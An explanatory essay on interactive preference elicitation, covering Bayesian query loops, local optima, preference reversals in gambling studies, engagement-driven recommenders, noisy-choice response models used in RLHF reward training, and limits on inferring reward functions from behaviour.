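# Interactive preference elicitation: whether it finds what a user wants, and how it stops at local optima

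## How a system learns what a user wants by asking

Preference elicitation means learning what a person prefers from their responses to questions or options. In the interactive form, each response shapes the next question. A shopping site does this when it asks whether price matters more than weight and then changes the laptops on display. Chatbot developers do something similar when they pay people to pick the better of two replies and train the chatbot on those picks.

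Asking is necessary because people seldom arrive with a usable description of what they want. In their tutorial *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak trace this difficulty to the options. A shopper who does not know what the shop stocks may ask for something that does not exist, or ask for too little and miss a product she would have liked much better. She also cannot rank hundreds of products by hand, so the system has to work from a few answers, though these are often sufficient. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier observes that a system can usually find the best decision without knowing all of a user's preferences, because many of them concern outcomes that cannot occur in the case at hand or would barely affect the choice.

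### The loop

The standard tool is a utility function: a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The user has such a function, or so the theory assumes, and the system has to estimate it. In Boutilier's version the procedure runs like this:

1. The system starts with an estimate, in the form of a probability for each utility function the user might have.
2. It selects a query, which is anything it puts to the user for a response: a question, a pair to compare, an option to criticise.
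3. The user responds.
4. The system updates the estimate. Utility functions that fit the response gain probability and the others lose it.
5. It works out which option now has the highest expected utility, meaning the average over all the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities.
6. It either proposes that option and stops, or goes back to step 2.

The update in step 4 is Bayes' rule. If P(u) is the probability of utility function u before the user gives response r to query q, the new probability is

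P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) × P(u) / Σ Pr(r | q, u′) × P(u′),

where the sum runs over every candidate function u′. The term Pr(r | q, u) is the response model, the system's assumption about how a user's preferences produce her answers.

For example, a customer might be choosing among four cameras. The shop's program has four candidate utility functions, each representing a type of customer, and uses past sales to assign them probabilities of 50, 10, 10 and 30 per cent. The numbers come from a worked example in Brafman and Domshlak, which uses abstract outcomes instead of cameras.

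| | Type 1 (50%) | Type 2 (10%) | Type 3 (10%) | Type 4 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Camera B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Camera C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Camera D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without asking anything, the program would recommend camera C, which has an expected utility of 3.3, compared with 3.1 for D. Instead it first asks the customer to rate camera D. A rating of 4 fits only type 1, so the program recommends D, while a rating of 3 fits only type 4, so it recommends C. In both cases she gets a camera worth 4 to her. A rating of 1 leaves types 2 and 3 equally likely, and B then has the highest expected utility, at 3.5. Averaged over the possible answers, asking the question raises her expected utility from 3.3 to 3.9, so it is worth asking unless the burden of answering exceeds 0.6 in utility.

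Now suppose the user is type 1, for whom D is the best camera in the shop, but she has seen only a photograph of it and mistakenly rates it 3. The program treats the rating as exact, concludes that she is type 4 and recommends C, which she values at 3. Her regret, the utility lost by taking one option instead of the best one available, is 1. Although the program computed the update correctly, its recommendation was wrong because of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and how the user actually answers or what she values.

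To account for mistaken answers, Boutilier gives each type of question a fixed chance of a mistaken yes and a mistaken no. Many other systems use a formula that makes errors more likely when two options are close in value. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) instead assumes a single true utility function and no errors in the user's answers or in the recording of them.

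Systems also differ in how they decide when to stop. The polyhedral method keeps the set of utility functions that agree with the answers so far and stops when that set is small enough. *Preference Construction* (2025) sets the number of rounds in advance. The conversational recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) makes its recommendation once the expected improvement from the best remaining question is too small. In example-critiquing, the system shows options, the user says what is wrong with them, and the user decides when to stop. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, expect users to continue until they can see no further improvement. None of these rules checks whether the user would still want the final option after seeing all the others.

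### Where the methods came from

The oldest source of these methods is decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by making their trade-offs explicit. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Analysts turned this theorem into an interview. They give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, they ask the client what probability p would make them indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and entering a lottery that pays the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The client's answer is the utility of that outcome.

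Other interview questions ask for trade-offs directly. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of asking whether, all else being equal, a flat of 30 square metres an hour away is better than one of 20 square metres five minutes away. A long list of such questions yields a precise model but tires the client, and even professionals give inconsistent answers. Recommender tools instead asked for as little as possible and inferred tastes from ratings and past purchases. Example-critiquing is somewhere between these approaches, since the user says only as much as she thinks worth saying.

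In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers turned to preferences because nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task like "give a helpful reply". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the origin of the method of that name (RLHF) to such tasks. Usually, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to score outputs as those people would, and further training pushes the system towards high scores.

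Preference elicitation mattered to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. LessWrong's *Preference*, a wiki page last edited in 2012 on a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, divides AI's methods for handling preferences into four steps: acquiring them from a user, modelling them mathematically, representing them in a formal language, and reasoning with them. It recommends a tutorial by Luke Muehlhauser and links the four steps to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The hope was that methods for recovering a utility function from people's inconsistent choices would help put that proposal into practice.

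Some commenters on the forum were not persuaded. One asked why anyone should study a person's unwise behaviour if the aim is to learn what a wiser version of that person would want. Another objected to any approximation of a person's preferences. A person checks a description of her preferences against the futures she can imagine, while a powerful optimiser searches every future it can bring about. It may choose one that fits the description slightly better than the rest but that she would find horrible. A defender replied that even a rough utility function would rank "not dying" highly, so the likely result was a somewhat worse world.

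The answer depends on how many options the optimiser can reach. With four cameras on a shelf, the defender is right, and a rough model leaves the customer a point or two worse off. A search over millions of options is far more likely to find one that the model badly overrates. This worry applies to a reward model as much as to extrapolated volition.

Researchers still disagree on a more basic question, whether preferences adequately represent human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that they do, which they regard as the dominant one in the field. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds that alignment strategies still tend to treat matching people's preferences as matching their values.

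### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

Finding out what a user wants is difficult partly because "preference" can mean three things. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in words, ratings or instructions. A customer shopping for a camera might ask for "something light, under 500 euros". A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices or behaviour, and the same customer may spend her whole visit looking at heavy cameras with long lenses. Her considered preference is what she would choose after seeing the relevant options and thinking about them. Perhaps she would then take a mid-weight camera at 550 euros, which neither her request nor her browsing indicated.

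The considered preference has the best claim to be what the user wants, because she still holds it after seeing the alternatives. It requires less than the "idealized" preference in AI Safety Book's *Preferences*, which assumes perfect information and judgment. Nobody has those, so nobody can observe an idealized preference, but an experimenter can at least show a person all the options and give her time to consider them.

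Viappiani and colleagues hold that people who do not know the available items well start without settled preferences and construct them as they learn what is available. If so, the single true utility function that the polyhedral method relies on may not exist when the system asks its first question, and the user's considered preference is partly a product of the search.

### Four ways to measure success

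Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so studies use substitutes. One is to fit the model to some of a person's choices and test how well it predicts later ones. This takes little effort and works wherever records of behaviour exist. But it tests the model against revealed preferences, so a system can get a perfect score by predicting a habit the user regrets.

A model with high average accuracy can also recommend the wrong item. A type 1 customer ranks the cameras D, C, B, A. A model that ranks them C, D, B, A orders five of the six pairs correctly but recommends C instead of D. A model that ranks them D, A, B, C recommends the right camera, even though it orders only three pairs correctly, which is what random guessing would achieve on average.

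Consumer research offers a more direct test. The user picks an option with the tool, then reviews every option in detail and says whether she would rather switch. Viappiani and colleagues, who credit the procedure to work such as Häubl and Trifts's *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (2000), used it in a housing study with 40 students. Of the available measures, it comes closest to the user's considered preference. However, it requires a catalogue small enough for a person to review in full. The housing researchers chose a listing of about 200 offers partly because a student could read all of it in under an hour. The test would not work for essays or treatment plans, because nobody can review every possible one.

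The review can also mislead. People who have already found a satisfactory flat tend to stick with it, as the same researchers expected of their students, and an on-screen description is a poor guide to street noise. Even when the result is reliable, a switch shows only that the tool missed the best option, not whether a wrong answer or a poor search caused the miss.

Living with a choice teaches a user some of what a description leaves out, so a researcher may ask weeks later whether she still endorses it. Perrault and Boutilier's *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* starts from the observation that people often answer more easily and accurately about conditions they are in, or have just been in, than about remote ones. A household can probably judge its thermostat setting more accurately in January than it could predict its preference in July.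 But a user's contentment is little evidence of whether she missed something better. She may be happy with her flat because she never saw a better one, or because she has got used to it.

With a simulated user this uncertainty disappears. The experimenter writes a program with a known utility function, lets it answer the queries and computes the regret exactly, over thousands of runs if needed. Viappiani and colleagues used simulated users to compare six ways of choosing suggestions before they recruited any students. These users stated a hidden preference whenever adding it to the model would make one of the displayed options the best choice. The researchers said that only tests with real users could show whether people behave this way. If a simulated user answers according to the same response model that the system assumes, the test excludes misspecification by design and cannot show how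 the system performs when that model is wrong.

### Truthful answers, poor result

The customer who misjudged a photograph lost utility because her answer was wrong. A user can also lose it while answering every question correctly. Suppose six options stand in a row, and the user's utilities for them are these:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

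The system shows the user an option and its immediate neighbours, and she moves whenever a neighbour is better. She starts at option 1, which is worth 3 to her, and moves to option 2, which is worth 5. The neighbours of option 2 are worth 3 and 4, so she truthfully answers that she prefers option 2, and stops. Option 6 is worth 9 to her, so her regret is 4.

Option 2 is a local optimum because no small change improves on it, although a better option exists further away. To reach option 6 by single steps, she would have to pass through options worth 4 and 2, which are both worse than the one she holds, so she can't get there by answering honestly. The result therefore depends on where she starts. From options 1, 2 or 3 she ends at option 2, worth 5, and from options 4, 5 or 6 she ends at option 6, worth 9.

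Different measures of success give different results here. A model of this user could correctly predict all her comparisons between neighbours, and she might well say a month later that she is content with option 2. Only a review of all six options, or a simulation in which the experimenter knows the utilities, would show that another option was better for her.

Her answers were already perfectly accurate, but the system never asked her to compare option 2 directly with option 6. A truthful answer to that one question would have taken her straight to 9. A system can therefore get perfectly accurate answers and still fail to reach a good outcome.

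## Why people's answers and choices can differ from what they want

The user who stopped at option 2 answered every question accurately, and the only failure was in the search. Real users' answers and choices are less reliable. Users may be unable to describe what they want, or may have no view until asked. They may answer differently when the same question is put in another form, or act on an impulse they would rather not have. In each case the system observes something other than the user's considered preference, and repeating the question does not always help.

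### Wants that are hard to put into words

A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought to mention it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) starts from this example and tests whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices.

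The 267 subjects, all U.S. adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Five were hard, with closer averages and usually more possible outcomes. The other six came from classic tests of expected utility theory, the account of choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern made precise. People's choices often violate this theory. For example, they may prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the experimenter cuts both chances of winning by the same factor.

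Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for her, and she could look at her choices while writing. Finally, she made 13 new choices between similar pairs. Her bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked using either her instructions or her earlier choices, so she had reason to take all of this seriously.

The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 the subject's first 13 choices and another copy her instructions, and had each predict her new choices. The copy with the choices got 74 per cent right and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. A copy that knew nothing about the subject got 65 per cent. Predictions from only two earlier choices did as well as predictions from the instructions if those choices came from the hard pairs or the classic tests. Two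 easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

The weakness seems to lie in how people write their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a subject's 13 choices, another copy of Claude that saw only this text predicted 73 per cent of her new choices, statistically no different from predictions based on the choices themselves. Claude's texts averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' 239. Text can therefore carry the information needed to predict choices, but because Claude derived its text from the choices, the result does not show that subjects had a clear rule in mind and failed to express it. Some may have had no rule. The result also depends on which model writes the instructions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

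Choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap between the two methods was widest among subjects who most often failed the classic tests. Each failure went with a loss of 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these subjects have more complicated preferences, which take more explaining. Subjects also did not know which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent, excluding ties, picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance.

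Ellis and Huang conclude that people communicate their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through instructions. However, they tested the agents only against more choices of the same form, made in the same half-hour session, so any consistent distortion in a subject's choices favours the agent that copies them. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payment" but then, out of nervousness, keeps taking the guaranteed payment. The agent given her choices predicts this and scores well, while the agent given her instructions scores badly. Yet if she went back over the list, she might say that her instructions were right and her choices were mistakes.

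The two agents disagreed about a quarter of the decisions. A stronger test would show the subject both picks in those cases, give her time to think, and ask which she stands by. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preference may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for instance because she is impatient or wants to look good. Lotteries on a screen are not very tempting, so choices in this experiment may be closer to considered preferences than choices made during an evening's browsing.

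### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Older research on gambles gives less reason to trust choices. Expected utility theory implies that someone who picks one bet over another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs such as the following:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
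|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot. They had not been indifferent when choosing. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average strength of preference for the safe bet was 3.10 when a student later reversed it and 3.06 when he did not.

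Taken together, the responses divided like this:

| | Higher price for safe bet | Higher price for long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness alone could produce such a table. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, the same in both tasks, and misreports this preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The four frequencies in this experiment would then require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but it can never be more than 0.25. The closest possible value is p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

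Their explanation is that people approach the two tasks differently. To name a price, a student starts from the amount he could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds, usually by too little. He needs to adjust very little for a 99 per cent chance of $4, but a lot for a 33 per cent chance of $16. A choice has no such starting point, and he can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. Differences in the amounts to win affected prices but not choices, while differences in the amounts to lose affected choices but not prices. Reversals were also less frequent in that experiment, where students named the most they would pay to play a bet instead of a selling price, so what a pricing question appears to reveal depends partly on whether it asks about buying or selling.

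People's choices can contradict the prices they set even when their own money is at stake. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), the same researchers ran the game in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel, and 44 people played it to the end. When both bets were favourable on average, players chose the safe one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they later priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 10 per cent of the time.

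The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. A player who sets a price by starting from the amount they could lose should price the long shot too low, and players who had chosen the long shot priced it below the safer bet 76 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that players merely inflate their prices because they enjoy gambling. The evidence from the losing bets is less complete, though, because the researchers left out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly because players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

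A student in one of the laboratory experiments had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. Yet each time he priced the two bets, he put a higher price on the long shot, and his final prices were 550 for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein used an imaginary trade to show him how he could lose points this way. He would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trade as often as she liked. He saw the point at once but could not say which answer was wrong. He said that he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that lowering its price below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational".

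Both of his answers were stable, which is a problem for a system that learns by asking and updating. If it had asked him only for prices, it would have grown more confident that he preferred the long shot, and if it had asked him only to choose, it would have grown equally confident of the opposite. Random mistakes average out as answers accumulate, but a shift caused by the form of the question does not. A system can detect such a shift by asking in both forms, but it still needs a reason to trust one answer over the other.

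### Preferences formed when someone asks

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded from two decades of such findings that people often construct a preference while answering, whereas traditional theory assumes they report one they already hold. He asked in what sense preferences exist if equivalent procedures produce different orderings of the same options.

A preference that someone constructs while making a decision may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed as they made a decision and then returned to what they had been before, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A shopping site that records what a customer valued while she was deciding, and reuses it the next month, may be relying on preferences she no longer has.

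People can also lose track of what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts experiments in which Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped their choices. Subjects noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. They noticed between 33 and 50 per cent of swaps involving moral and political attitudes. This suggests that people hold firmer preferences about things that matter to them, though a missed swap may also reflect poor attention or memory. The invented reasons are more worrying for a system that asks "why did you pick this one?", because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the user had that reason, or any reason, when she chose.

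The same doubt applies to the people whose judgements train chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research in which people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers, apparently because many had no opinion to report. A rater comparing two routine greetings may have no preference either, but she still has to enter a rating, and the reward model is trained on it like any other. According to the paper, the doubt is greatest for contested judgements, and when one reply is clearly better than the other, the rating probably does reflect a stable preference.

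Asking again after a delay is therefore a useful check. If a rater's second answers are unrelated to her first, the system could learn little from either set. But even matching answers may reflect a habit of answering that form of question rather than what she wants, as the student's two bets did.

### Impulses the person does not endorse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model of online browsing from the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. She may be hoping that someone will move the bowl, even though the host could take her eating as proof that she wants more.

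The user in their model has two parts. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she visits the platform.

As long as system 2 is interested, an item is worth v to it on average, while the user could get W by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which the researchers call its moreishness. A session therefore has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. Once system 2 has had enough, she stays only while system 1 keeps her there. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Together they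 give

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, she does not visit. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give results like these:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
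| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the model, a session of 20 items can leave a user with a utility of 20 or zero, and the platform sees only that she consumed 20 items. If it lengthens sessions by increasing moreishness alone, engagement peaks where her utility reaches zero. Beyond that point she quits, even though her sessions had been getting longer. This can happen even though the platform is trying to make her happy, because it uses engagement as a proxy for happiness.

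Some moreishness can be good for her if tempting items are also more valuable to system 2. With v = 2 + 0.4p, for example, her utility rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. This is why the researchers distinguish salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, from chips.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if people work this way, they can use an app more and be worse off. The proof cannot show how often this happens. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which a sceptic would dispute. Still, system 2 controls the decision to open the app in their model, so whether a user comes back is better evidence of what she wants than how long she scrolls.

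Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter, which ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger and so on. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one.

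Overall, users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, even though these ratings show that they like its political tweets less. The effects on ratings are small, though, and across all tweets engagement was not a bad guide to what people said they wanted.

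The researchers then simulated a third timeline from each user's ten top-rated tweets out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users gave these ratings deliberately, so impulse alone does not explain the bias.

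Milli and colleagues caution that the pool of tweets was small and that Twitter's ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents for users to approve of. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. And by the twentieth tweet in a row, users may not have considered the preferences they stated carefully.

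### Whether there is a true preference to find

A common approach is to assume that a person has a true preference and that their answers and choices reflect it with errors. On this view, the student with the two bets has one true ranking of them, and one of his answers is wrong. In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly suggested that the strain of combining different kinds of information can lead people to take shortcuts that misrepresent their underlying values.

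Some support comes from their interviews with 11 students who had reversed their preferences in the experiment with real winnings. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how the trade would drain their points, which is how people behave when someone points out a mistake. The other two refused to change anything. But the interviewer pressed harder the longer a student held out, so some may have put together a consistent ranking on the spot to satisfy him.

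If people construct their preferences, as Slovic later held, there may be no earlier ranking to recover. A user can still form a considered preference, but it may not be the only one she could have formed. For example, she might prefer one bet after carefully comparing the two side by side, and the other after pricing each just as carefully. Whoever designs the questions would then be choosing which of these considered preferences she forms.

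The way a question is asked is most likely to change the answer when the options are nearly equal in value, like the two bets, whose average payoffs differ by a cent. When one flat is far better for a client than another, most sensible ways of asking should lead her to the same one.

Some conflicts do not look like errors. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes people who procrastinate although they would rather get on with the task, and people with prejudices they do not want. An addict may want to continue, but if he had never started, he would have wanted never to start. A learner that assumes the user knows what she wants and that she acts on it could take either her behaviour or her words as the truth, and nothing in its design favours one over the other.

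Armstrong suggests that the learner should also model meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It would start with revealed preferences and correct for a bias only where the person herself, at some level, regards it as one. This gives a reason for siding with system 2, which Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume was right. The host should move the bowl if the party guest does not endorse her snacking, but can refill it if she does.

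In this scheme higher-level preferences overrule lower ones, which causes problems when a higher-level rule needs exceptions. Many people would endorse the rule that adding an option they do not take should not change their choice among the others. A diner who orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry seems confused. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy would take a smaller one if the largest were missing. She breaks the rule for a good reason, and allowing the exception requires a preference at a still higher level.

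Asking people which of their preferences they endorse also influences their answers, so Armstrong considers using only behaviour that the AI could not have affected, such as the person's actions over the past year. Giving priority to people's preferences about their own preferences can still produce the wrong result. For example, a man whose friends mock his taste in music may wish he did not have it, but after more thought he might give up that wish instead of the music.

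Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale, so giving each option a single utility number can impose a comparison the person never made. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people with a stake in them. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Buying a camera is probably one such task.

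Their proposal helps more with some of the cases above than with others. A good host does not refill every bowl that empties, and a standard for assistants could include a similar rule about content that is hard to stop consuming. But no such standard can settle which of two decent flats a particular client should take. A good letting agent still has to ask her and decide how to interpret her answer.

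## Inferring preferences from answers, and what the answers cannot settle

To interpret an answer, a system needs a response model, and most systems use the same one. If a user's utilities for two options are u(A) and u(B), the system assumes that she picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

When options A and B are equally good, the user picks each half the time. The better A is than B, the more often she picks A. The number β sets how consistent she is. If A is better by 1, she picks it 62 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3. At β = 0 she answers at random.

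Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the economists' binary logit. AI researchers often call a user who fits it "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational". Most reward models are also trained with this formula, by adjusting their scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that u exists before the user answers, so it does not account for preferences that she constructs while answering.

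### Steady bias and false confidence

Suppose a system sets β to 1 and assigns equal odds to two hypotheses, that A is better than B by 1 and that A is worse by 1. The user would choose A with a probability of 73 per cent under the first hypothesis and 27 per cent under the second, so each answer for A multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.7. The system therefore assigns a probability of 73 per cent to A being better after one answer for A, and 95 per cent after three. An answer for B divides the odds by the same factor, so a mistaken answer cancels only one correct answer.

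Now suppose A is really worse by 1, but the page always shows it first. Being first adds 2 to A's appeal when the user clicks, but adds nothing to its value to her afterwards. She therefore chooses as if A were better by 1, and picks it 73 per cent of the time. The system receives the same answers as it would from someone who really prefers A, so it assigns the same probability to A being better. After 100 answers, about 73 of them for A, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis are around 10²⁰ to 1.

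A lower β makes the system less confident but doesn't correct its mistake. At β = 0.1 each answer counts for a tenth as much, but the same 100 answers still leave the system 99 per cent confident that A is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β, which standard methods keep fixed, to give less weight to answers that are likely to be biased. This can help if the system can identify which answers to discount and has others to rely on, but here every answer has the same bias.

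The system could also consider a third hypothesis, that A is worse by 1 and the user has a bias worth 2 towards it. This predicts the same answers as the hypothesis that A is better by 1 and she has no bias, so asking more questions about this pair in this order won't change the odds between the two.

Her answers also don't determine the scale of her utilities, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the utility gap. Doubling the gap and halving β changes no prediction. For example, a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 2 with β = 0.5 both give 73 per cent. The system therefore can't distinguish a careful user with mild preferences from a careless user with strong ones. This does no harm if the system only has to find the best option for her, since both descriptions rank the options in the same order. But the scale matters when the system weighs her gain against someone else's, or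 decides whether a better recommendation is worth another minute of her time.

### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the trouble with bias is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which includes all of her biases and mistakes and turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that the learner is given what she would do in every situation, and only has to work out which reward function and planner produced this behaviour.

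It cannot, because every reward function fits. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would turn it into the behaviour the learner observed. Take a customer who always picks camera D:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| D most of all | Picks what she wants most |
| D least of all | Picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Picks D regardless |

These explanations all fit every choice she has made and every choice she will make, so watching her for longer does not help tell them apart. This is a serious risk for a system that acts on its guess. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

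The learner cannot reliably single out the first explanation by preferring the simplest one that fits, even if the others seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, a sensible explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for what she wants and one for how she chooses.

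Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the truth. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does so. "She wants to do whatever she does" adds almost nothing to that program. A realistic explanation must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would include many such details.

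The claim that realistic explanations are much longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes. The argument about minus signs holds without the conjecture in any programming language where reversing a sign takes little code, and it shows that we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their opposite.

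Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could learn these from behaviour alone. The noisy-choice formula is one such assumption, since it rules out a user who picks what she wants least. But it is too strong, because it also rules out systematic bias.

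A weaker assumption would be enough to correct for the user who favours whatever comes first. Suppose the system shows her two identical cameras, and she picks the first one 88 per cent of the time. If the system assumes that identical cameras are worth the same to her, it can use the formula to calculate that her bias towards the first position is 2. Subtracting this from A's apparent advantage of 1 correctly shows that A is worse by 1. The system must also assume that the bias is equally strong in both questions, or the correction won't work.

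Asking the user which of her choices were mistakes does not remove the need for assumptions, because even the order of the questions can change her answer, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

### Which ambiguities matter

Even with the right response model and unlimited data, a learner may be unable to recover a unique reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given each of several kinds of data. They count the remaining ambiguity as harmless if all of those reward functions lead to the same result in the task at hand.

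| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the best behaviour | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Comparisons without errors | At least the overall scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors that follow the formula and a known β | Only rewards for events that cannot happen |
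| Preferences between gambles over whole runs of behaviour | The overall scale, rewards for events that never occur, and bonuses that cancel out |

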